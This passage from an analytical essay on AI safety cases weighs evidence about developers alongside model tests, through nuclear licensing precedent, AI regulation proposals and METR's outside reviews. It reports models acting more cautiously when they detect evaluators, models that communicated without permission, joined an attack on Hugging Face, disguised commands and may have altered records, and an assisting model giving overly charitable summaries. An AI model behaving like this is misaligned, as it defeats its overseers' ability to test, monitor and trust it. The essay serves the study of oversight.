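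John McDermid, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier complained about process evidence. His complaint is compatible with the BIG argument, because a safety case of this kind still requires direct evidence about the AI system.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in training. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI asks for an argument before training starts or continues. This moves the safety case to an earlier stage, which Feakins and colleagues had accused AI developers of neglecting.

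Much of the content is technical, including tests of the secure environments where models train. But OpenAI also included rules for its own staff, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, described for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Someone from another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
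- Senior leaders then review the case. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by the deadline.
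- Internal oversight bodies can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its claims are true.

If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must activate a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it is also supposed to investigate the cause and publish what it finds.

Most of these rules address the third counter-case. The veto and performance reviews concern governance, the written dissent concerns culture, and tamper-proof records of training and evaluations would help protect the test infrastructure. But the publication of the guidelines is weak evidence of how OpenAI behaves, because a company that meant to ignore them could have published the same list. OpenAI was also still putting them into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them within weeks. Publication does,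 however, give outsiders something definite to check.

The guidelines would become stronger evidence once they had produced records:

| Guideline | Evidence that it works | Doubt that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Written dissent | Past dissents, the replies, and changes to training runs | Dissenters may depend on the training team's managers for promotion |
| Individual veto | Vetoes used, with reasons and consequences | A lack of vetoes could mean safe runs or timid reviewers |
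| Performance reviews | Cases where safety work affected a leader's rating or pay | Leaders may hide incidents to protect their ratings |
| Automatic pause | Logs of real pauses and results of surprise drills | Staff may acknowledge alerts without investigating them |
| Auditor access | A report listing what auditors requested and what they received | A company that selects its auditors may choose lenient ones |

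The performance reviews could backfire in a second way. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the executives whom OpenAI would hold accountable for training runs include research heads and research vice-presidents. They are also among the people who can veto a run. Being accountable gives them a reason to be careful, but a research head who wants the run to go ahead is not an independent check on it.

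Automatic pauses are easier to verify than the other rules because they do not require a manager to make an unpopular decision at the time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes software the company has built that could help to enforce them. The software tracks OpenAI's research models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to stop the models if the software itself fails. An auditor could test both features with a drill. But the 35 seconds do not include the time taken to decide, so where people make that decision, the drill would not show how long they would take.

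Past behaviour can show more about such decisions. OpenAI paused a large training run in the summer of 2026 and restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, while continuing to hold back some smaller experimental runs. This is a single episode that OpenAI itself reported, but it is better evidence than the guidelines that the company will keep to its commitments, because an insincere company could publish rules much more easily than it could leave a large training run idle.

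### Whether good process shows a safe product

Defenders of the system-only view can still object that good practice does not guarantee a safe product. That would refute only the claim that organisational evidence is sufficient for safety, whereas Barrett and colleagues claim that it is necessary. If J means that deployment is justified, P that the product evidence is good and O that the organisational evidence is good, their claim is:

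J → (P and O)

It does not follow that O → J, or even that P and O together are always enough.

The claim that organisational evidence is always necessary is more doubtful. A developer might publish a small model for anyone to download. Outsiders could then test the exact version that people will use, the developer could not alter the copies, and nobody would rely on the developer to monitor customers. If independent tests showed that the model was too weak to be dangerous, the developer's culture would hardly matter. Barrett and colleagues restrict their argument to systems capable of causing severe harm, which excludes most such examples.

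A more precise rule would require organisational evidence wherever a claim depends on something the developer did without outside observation or has yet to do. Northmoor would need some of this evidence to support the test results, unless another laboratory repeated the tests, and much more to support its promises to maintain safeguards and report incidents.

Supporters of this position also differ over how much a good organisation should gain. In the third counter-case, bad organisational evidence can defeat a safety case, but good evidence cannot strengthen it beyond what the test results support. Northmoor could not use a spotless record to excuse a worrying result. Koopman and Wagner, by contrast, let a strong safety culture make up for some of the missing test data, which is reasonable when early failures are small enough to learn from. The stricter rule is better for Tern, where the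 first failure could be a catastrophe.

Either way, Northmoor would be writing about itself. It could leave an embarrassing dissent out of the file or choose which employees the reviewers met, so the new claims would need checking as much as the old ones. Checking them would take a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues needed four person-months to review one published case, even without inspecting internal records or interviewing staff. Much of the work would also be the same for every model, since Northmoor's managers, veto rules and reporting culture would probably change little between Tern and its successor. A regulator could avoid repeating this work by examining the company once and applying the findings to all its models.

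## The view that developers should be judged separately, through licences and company rules

On the third position, a regulator should decide whether Northmoor is fit to develop dangerous models at all before anyone considers the safety case for Tern. The regulator would examine the company once, for candour, competence and staying power, and could refuse or withdraw its licence. The safety case would then deal only with Tern. The judgment of Northmoor would be formal, because the company could see it and appeal against it, but it would not be an input to the safety case.

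Northmoor could release Tern only if the regulator had found the company fit and the safety case succeeded, so good test results could not make up for a record of deceit.

Much of this view's appeal comes from regulators' legal powers. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case had only public documents, whereas a regulator can demand internal records, question managers under oath and punish lies. The US Food and Drug Administration once tried a similar approach by certifying makers of medical software, but the idea is much older in nuclear power.

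### Character and competence in nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to demand information about an applicant's technical and financial qualifications and its "character". Neither the Act nor the NRC's rules define character. In the 1980s the NRC's judges had to decide what it meant, because Houston Lighting & Power wanted to operate the South Texas Project, two reactors whose construction had been troubled.

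The appeal decision, the NRC's *Houston Lighting & Power Company (South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2)* (1985), recounts that NRC staff carried out more than seventy inspections and investigations over about six years and issued more than forty notices of broken rules or commitments. A special investigation that ended in February 1980 found 22 violations and confirmed allegations that quality inspectors had been harassed and intimidated. The NRC proposed a $100,000 penalty and ordered the company to show why safety-related construction should not stop. The company accepted most of the findings and paid the penalty.

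In September 1980 the commissioners told a licensing board to make "an early and separate decision" on whether these events justified refusing an operating licence. Supporters of the third position want something close to this for AI. The commissioners said that leaving too much responsibility to the building contractor, or failing to stay informed about the work, could be enough on its own for refusal. They reasoned that a licensing decision is largely a prediction, and that a company's past neglect is relevant to how it will run a reactor.

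The NRC's staff (1981) advised the board on how to judge character. Inspectors could not check everything, so the NRC depended on companies for accurate information, and a company's act of concealment could therefore matter more than what it had concealed. The staff also cited the Supreme Court's warning, in a 1957 case about admission to the bar, that people can define "good moral character" almost any way they like, which lets officials use it to justify arbitrary refusals. To avoid this, the staff recommended considering only traits with a rational connection to running a nuclear plant, such as truthfulness and a willingness to follow the rules.

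The board largely adopted this solution in its March 1984 decision, published in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984). The table lists what the board considered relevant, with possible counterparts for an AI developer.

| Requirement | What the board considered | Counterpart at Northmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Expertise of staff and managers | Skill of the red team and the security staff |
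| Competence | An organisation that lets experts use their expertise | Whether testers can delay a release |
| Competence | Written programmes that require them to use it | Rules on which changes to Tern require new tests |
| Character | Candour towards the regulator | Accuracy of earlier safety reports |
| Character | Response to past violations | What the company changed after incidents |
| Character | Responsibility for the project, and knowledge of it | Whether managers know what contractors and models are doing |

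The company and the NRC's staff had both argued that nobody could assess character and competence separately. The board disagreed and required an applicant to show both. It thought that a skilled company should not get a licence if it was unlikely to apply its skill, and that good character could not make up for incompetence. It also declined to condemn an organisation for one employee's failings without considering how senior the employee was, how serious the failings were and how the organisation responded.

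The parties disagreed most about whether the company's reforms should count. The company had replaced its contractor, Brown & Root, in late 1981. A citizens' group that opposed the licence wanted the board to ignore such remedies and judge the company on its conduct before the 1980 order. The board instead asked whether the past conduct was bad enough to justify refusal by itself, as a deliberate lack of candour might be, and whether the whole record, including the remedies, gave reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. It found no basis "at this time" for refusing a licence.

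The NRC appeal board approved this standard in February 1985 without deciding whether the company was fit. It pointed out that under its rules the NRC expects builders to make mistakes, report them and correct them. A company that does so is behaving as the NRC intended. In its final decision, in the summer of 1986, the licensing board found the company's character and competence adequate and authorised both licences. The appeal board affirmed that decision in October, in the NRC's *Houston Lighting and Power Company (South Texas Project, Units 1 and 2)* (1986).

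The case is good evidence that a regulator can turn "character" into questions about conduct that it can settle with testimony and records. It is much weaker evidence that the answers predict safety, because one approval doesn't show how often such boards are right. The inquiry was also slow. The "early" decision came provisionally after three and a half years and became final after nearly six. A frontier model would be obsolete long before then, so an inquiry of this kind could only assess the company.

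### The British tests for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* tests the product and the company separately. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling or monitoring it, in the places and circumstances for which the government authorises it. The government must judge safety by principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

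Each authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually likely to be its manufacturer or the developer of its software. Under section 6 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that this entity is:

- of good repute
- of good financial standing
- capable of competently meeting its obligations.

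The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. This helps explain the financial requirement, because a company that runs out of money may stop fixing its software while its cars are still on the road. Northmoor could have the same problem if it could no longer afford to monitor Tern's users. The Act sets the same three objectives for licensing companies that oversee journeys with nobody in charge of the vehicle.

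The Act sets separate tests for the vehicle and the company, but a single authorisation decision depends on both. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the self-driving test and any initial requirements, including those for the company, are met. A later failure on either count could also end the authorisation.

So far, the Act is a precedent mainly for how such a scheme could be designed. It does not define "good repute", and the government intends to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, according to its guidance, *Automated passenger service permits*. Nobody yet knows whether a minister would refuse a well-tested car because of its maker's reputation.

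### The case for regulating AI companies

The best-known argument for regulating frontier AI at the company level is Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They propose that the law cover developers based on a fact about the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most earlier proposals covered any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, often 10²⁶ operations.

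Ball and Ramakrishnan think thresholds for individual models quickly become outdated. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the proposed threshold but outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. If lawmakers instead regulated any model with a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for such abilities.

They also point to risks that no test of a model would reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, for instance, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can supply unpublished facts about biological weapons.

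Their comparison between drugs and banking explains why the company should matter more for some products. A manufacturer can rarely make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Tern is more like the bank's product, because Northmoor runs it on its own computers and can change it or its safeguards at any time.

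Regulating the company also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. Northmoor would have to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. It would also have to report major decisions between those dates, and could not avoid doing so by calling a major change a minor update. This would help with its second sub-claim, that the deployed version is the tested one.

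None of this shows that a regulator should judge whether a developer is trustworthy. A company that spends $1 billion on research could be scrupulous or dishonest. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger determines which companies a regulator supervises, and they deliberately leave open what the supervision should involve. The options they list include publishing safety information, appointing a chief risk officer and hiring independent auditors. The strictest is site licences and constant inspection, as at nuclear plants, and it is the only one that resembles a test of a developer's fitness.

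They respond to the worry that companies would split up their spending to stay below the limit by noting that courts and regulators already have ways to disregard such arrangements. Their answer is weaker for a future in which smaller developers can build models that help with biological weapons. They accept that company-based rules for the largest developers would then be inadequate, but think such rules would still be necessary.

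### What current law requires of AI companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its strictest duties depend on both the company and the model. They apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they do. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

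Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check what the companies say. California can therefore punish a developer for dishonesty, but it does not decide in advance whether the developer is honest enough to build frontier models. A $1 million penalty is also small for companies of this size, at 0.1% of a $1 billion annual research budget.

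The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further into how a company works. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory must say who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks, and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. It must also promote a healthy "risk culture". Signs of this include leaders who explain the safety framework to staff, risk assessors who are independent enough to be unbiased, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they feel able to raise concerns.

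The Code partly separates the assessment of a company from the assessment of its models. A developer describes how it allocates responsibility in its company-wide framework, and argues in a separate report on each model that the risks are acceptable. Both documents go to the European Commission's AI Office, which could compare them. But the Code does not require the office to certify a developer's culture before reading a model report.

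The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A developer whose release is blocked this way cannot tell whether officials object to its model or to the company. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complained that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks.

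Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law by early December. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describes three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would include the power to block a dangerous model but no binding federal safety standards.
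- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would probably learn the most about how developers behave. Evaluators who worked at Northmoor every day could see whether staff reviewed flagged conversations. But a power to block Tern is different from a power to decide that Northmoor should not develop such models.

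### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, member-funded organisation that polices American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year. Three days after the announcement, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

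Hassabis's proposed AI body would borrow FINRA's structure mainly to test models. It would create benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). FINRA's work, by contrast, includes licensing securities professionals and enforcing rules on how they behave, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. To support the third position, the AI body would also need to decide who could join, and membership would have to be a condition of releasing a frontier model.

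Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such a regulator would be more independent of the industry, but this proposal is also mainly about controlling models.

Self-regulation would be awkward in such a small industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without losing much income. If five AI developers paid equal fees to their regulator, expelling one would cost it a fifth of its fee income.

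### Keeping a finding up to date

A finding that Northmoor is fit could be out of date within months. A new chief executive might cut the safety team, or a rival's release might persuade managers to stop reviewing conversations. Some invented numbers show how often the regulator would have to look. Suppose that a fit developer has a 5% chance each year of deteriorating so badly that it drops its safeguards, and that every review detects this and restores them. If T is the number of years between reviews, the share of time without safeguards is roughly:

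0.05 × T ÷ 2

With a review every five years, Tern would be without safeguards about 12.5% of the time, and with a yearly review about 2.5%. The limit in the earlier example was 0.5%, and meeting it would take a review about every ten weeks.

Supporters can reply that a licence need not depend on a single finding. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence after granting it, and an NRC licensing board (1993) held that only a company with the necessary character and competence could take over a licence from another. A similar rule for AI could require a new examination after a merger or a change of leadership. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further and lets the transport secretary suspend an authorisation on suspicion that a requirement is not being met, while officials investigate.

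These powers resolve the objection only if the regulator learns of the deterioration in time. It would know about a merger, which is public, but might not hear about a decision to stop reviewing conversations. Frequent reporting and surprise inspections would help, but the regulator would then be supervising Northmoor almost continuously, which would cost far more than issuing it a licence.

### Refusing one of a handful of developers

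Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. Refusing a licence to one of them could destroy a business worth billions of dollars, disrupt its customers and reduce competition among the rest. A government that used the company's models for defence would be especially reluctant to refuse it a licence.

Nuclear regulators have refused licences over honesty, but the clearest example in the NRC staff's memorandum involves a much less important licence than a power plant's. In 1964 the NRC's predecessor upheld a refusal to renew a testing laboratory's licence for radioactive material, after the laboratory had made false statements and repeatedly broken its obligations. The owners of the South Texas Project got their licences despite a poor inspection record. The board may have been right that the company had reformed. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt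 that a regulator would shut out a leading AI developer.

However, a regulator could get results without refusing a licence. Houston Lighting & Power replaced its contractor during the inquiry into the company's fitness. It had other reasons, including years of construction problems, but the risk of losing the licence must have added to them. An AI regulator could also use smaller penalties, such as limiting Northmoor to less capable models until it had hired enough security staff. The Trump administration's willingness to hold up releases suggests that governments will sometimes act against leading developers, although delaying one product is much easier than closing a company's main business. The power to close a company's main business would also be open to political misuse.

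### Joining the two judgments

Judging the company separately from the product can leave questions that neither review covers. This happened in the early 1970s at the Midland nuclear plant in Michigan, according to the NRC staff's memorandum. A licensing board approved the builder's plan for quality control, but thought that another official was responsible for making sure the company carried it out. In 1973 an appeal board ruled that the licensing board also had to consider whether managers were willing to follow the plan, because a good plan was worth little if they were not.

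Suppose that Northmoor's safety case for Tern depends on staff reviewing every flagged conversation within a day. The licensing authority knows that Northmoor often falls behind on such work, but considers the problem too minor to justify withdrawing the licence. The reviewers of the safety case assume that Northmoor will keep its promise because it is licensed. Both groups could do their jobs properly and still approve a release that neither would have approved if it had known all the facts.

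Britain solves this by giving both judgments to the same minister. An AI regulator could do the same, or the licensing authority could send its findings to whoever reviews the safety case. But the reviewers would have to decide what to do with them. A licence shows only that Northmoor met a minimum standard, whereas the earlier calculation for Tern required 99.5% confidence that its safeguards would continue. If the reviewers lower their confidence because of delays recorded in the licensing file, they make a judgment of the developer an input to the safety case, which the third position was supposed to avoid. If they ignore the file, the gap remains.

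Licensing would therefore work best for excluding clearly unfit developers and collecting evidence about the others. That evidence would still come largely from the companies themselves. The NRC's staff acknowledged a similar reliance on companies in nuclear power in 1981, when they said the agency mainly reviewed and audited what companies did because it had too few people to inspect everything.

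## The view that outside checks should replace trust in the developer

A regulator with too few inspectors has to decide which of a company's statements to believe. Supporters of the fourth position want to reduce the number it has to take on trust. They argue that if a reader has to trust Northmoor's account of its own tests, the safety case is missing evidence that someone outside the company should collect. Outsiders would have access to Tern and to Northmoor's records and staff, and would report what they found, so nobody would have to decide whether Northmoor was honest.

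Unlike the system-only view, this one lets outsiders examine the company's conduct as well as its model. For example, an evaluator with access to Northmoor's review queue could count how many flagged conversations staff had read within a day. The evaluator would not have to judge the company's character to do this.

### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that AI companies permanently embed outside evaluators, partly to verify promises to slow down. Later that month, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it was too early to talk about verification. She thinks that companies' claims about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether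 a model would undermine its overseers. A good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

Cotra concludes that companies and outsiders must first produce much more evidence. If Northmoor said "our monitoring is robust," the claim would be too vague to check. An evaluator could test the claim that "staff read 97% of flagged conversations within a day in March," but only after somebody had collected the figures.

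She also wants evaluators to practise evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers could then form their own views instead of accepting an evaluator's judgment calls, and could tell rigorous evaluators from lenient ones. Rival companies could try out each other's safety methods, which they can rarely discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but have little to gain from faster development could help write safety standards.

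Cotra concedes that outside scientists will generally still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright. This requires less trust than relying on their judgment, because a second evaluator or a leaked document could expose a lie about what a transcript contained, while a poor reading of ambiguous evidence might never be noticed.

Evidence transparency would be harder to apply to Tern. Commercial secrecy is the main obstacle to publishing evidence about loss of control, but detailed evidence about a model's knowledge of biological weapons could also help an attacker. Northmoor would have to limit some of it to vetted specialists, and everyone else would still have to trust the specialists' judgment.

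### What an auditor would see

"Independently audited" can mean that someone spent two weeks sending questions to a model, or that a team spent years inside the company. Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) to show the difference. The table lists the access they describe for three of these levels and applies it to Northmoor.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What would still rest on Northmoor's word |
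|---|---|---|
| Limited (AAL-1) | A few weeks with one system; access to several versions and settings through the interface that customers' software uses; some internal information about the system and related decisions | That one of those versions is the version on sale, and that the internal information is not a flattering selection |
| Moderate (AAL-2) | Months or more; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, with the power to switch off safeguards; unredacted safety cases; samples of training and testing logs; staff interviews; some continuous monitoring | That the samples are typical, and that nothing important lies outside them |
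| High (AAL-3) | Several years; full access to the models' inner workings, more continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern | That staff are not hiding things that leave no record |

The fourth level is for continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

A limited audit could test Northmoor's claim that Tern lacks the dangerous capability, but it would reveal little about whether staff maintain the safeguards or report incidents. Auditors begin to gather evidence on those promises at the moderate level, where they look at company practices and interview staff. Audits at the higher levels also take longer than a frontier model usually stays current. An auditor who stayed for several years would work across many models and learn more about the company than about any one model.

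### Replaying a test

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, has proposed that tests of AI systems should be replayable, so that people who doubt a result can run the test again. To make its bioweapon tests replayable, Northmoor would have to keep the exact prompts, tools, settings and scoring rules, and the version of Tern it tested. Another laboratory could then repeat the tests and check whether Tern passed about as often as Northmoor had reported, though the answers would not be identical because a language model's output is normally partly random.

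A second laboratory that repeats a developer's evaluation exactly can catch invented or selectively reported results, but it will miss any dangerous ability that the original test was too weak to reveal. To look for those abilities, it also needs the freedom to change the prompts or fine-tune the model.

Outside checks must also prove that the tested model is the one customers use. Northmoor could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file. But customers reach Tern over the internet and can't see which file Northmoor's servers are running. An inspector in the data centre could compare that file's fingerprint with the published one, or Northmoor could use secure chips that sign a statement of what they have loaded. The check would also have to cover the instructions, tools and filters around the model.

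Outsiders without such access could compare behaviour instead. Suppose that Northmoor secretly swapped Tern for a version that gave a noticeably different answer to 2% of prompts. The chance that n prompts would all miss the difference is 0.98ⁿ, so an evaluator who wanted a 95% chance of noticing would need:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 149 prompts

That is cheap, but the calculation assumes that Tern treats the evaluator like any other customer. Volkswagen programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests, and language models may learn to behave differently when tested without anyone programming them to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models answered more cautiously when the user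 seemed to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user.

### What METR saw and what it took on trust

METR's work is the best evidence of how outside checks operate in practice. By early November 2026, it had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to its *Updates*. These reports are close to safety cases because Anthropic uses them to argue that the danger from its models is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging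 Face.

| | Anthropic, October 2025 | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Hugging Face attack |
| What METR saw | The full risk report, a draft internal review, sample test data, and one employee in a structured interview | The full risk report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | About 1,300 records of models at work, 1.2 million message-board entries, and nine researchers |
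| What it accepted on the company's statement | Estimates of the growth in computing power between models; that no employee had reported a breach of policy on sabotage | Private explanations, including that staff had checked training tasks an automatic scan had missed | That the records were unredacted; that OpenAI's own researchers could not use the main model either |
| What the company withheld from the public | Short passages on training methods, differences between models and internal research | Five passages of the risk report; METR also reworded one minor point in its review | All but thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning; some details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model |
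| What METR concluded | The risk of catastrophic sabotage was low | The risk was very low but not negligible | About 1,200 models communicated without permission, and about 700 joined the attack |

For the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had done only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

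One of Anthropic's answers to METR was probably wrong. The company first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure is a concern because it can teach a model to hide bad reasoning instead of abandoning it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR's question led Anthropic to correct what seems to have been an honest mistake. But Anthropic itself searched for the evidence and reported it, so a company that preferred its first answer could probably have kept it.

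Much of the March 2026 review depended on private correspondence. Anthropic's replies led METR to soften or drop several objections, but readers of the risk report could not see all the information behind those changes. In one reply, Anthropic disclosed flaws in a test of covert sabotage that had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

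METR also found an overstatement by comparing the risk report with another Anthropic document. According to the report, none of the 16 employees surveyed believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally thought this likely or already possible, but changed their answers after the company followed up. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody had to trust Anthropic to know this, but such evidence comes too late for anyone deciding whether to release a model.

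In May, METR (2026) was more critical of Anthropic's case on a different risk, that its models might automate research and development. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the company if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report, which, among other things, had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any important field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took account of Anthropic's planned corrections and still found the support inadequate. If METR had only endorsed or rejected the conclusion, readers would have thought Anthropic's argument was better than it was.

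### The investigation at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation began with a two-day visit to OpenAI's offices by Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra, both of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 285 records, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the selection might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much larger set.

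METR then picked 100 messages at random from the models' message board and looked for the record of the model that wrote each one. The results suggested that the larger set covered the models responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The investigators could measure how much was missing, so they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had chosen the records fairly. Supporters of outside checks want more tests like this.

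Other doubts were harder to remove. More than 7% of the records contained commands that the models had disguised as other commands, though every case the investigators found was small and obvious. By 19 July, models had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted the message board. METR could not rule out that the models had altered the board before OpenAI copied it the next day.

The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so their independence from OpenAI's staff depended partly on an OpenAI model. They delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors and some overly charitable summaries in its work. They saw no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have detected one.

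OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training and how the company planned to prevent a repetition. Anyone deciding whether to approve OpenAI's next model would want answers to all three. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that METR's and Redwood's assessment informed the company's own analysis. But METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement does not show that the report is accurate.

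### More access and more redaction

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that six people would get company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms were much better than the earlier ones, which still applied to a review published five days later by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked the review, though it made no redactions.

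The larger project ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR contributed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

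Access to the private risk report was important because the public version, though defensible, conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic stated publicly that AI had "not yet" sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

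But the public could not see most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So readers had to rely on METR's judgment about how to interpret the most important evidence, which is what Cotra had hoped to avoid.

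Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence may be good. If publishing it would speed up Anthropic's rivals, that could increase the danger that METR was measuring. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce the dependence on METR without Anthropic having to publish anything, if that evaluator reached its own view before reading METR's.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it for money or operations. METR meets most of this standard. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

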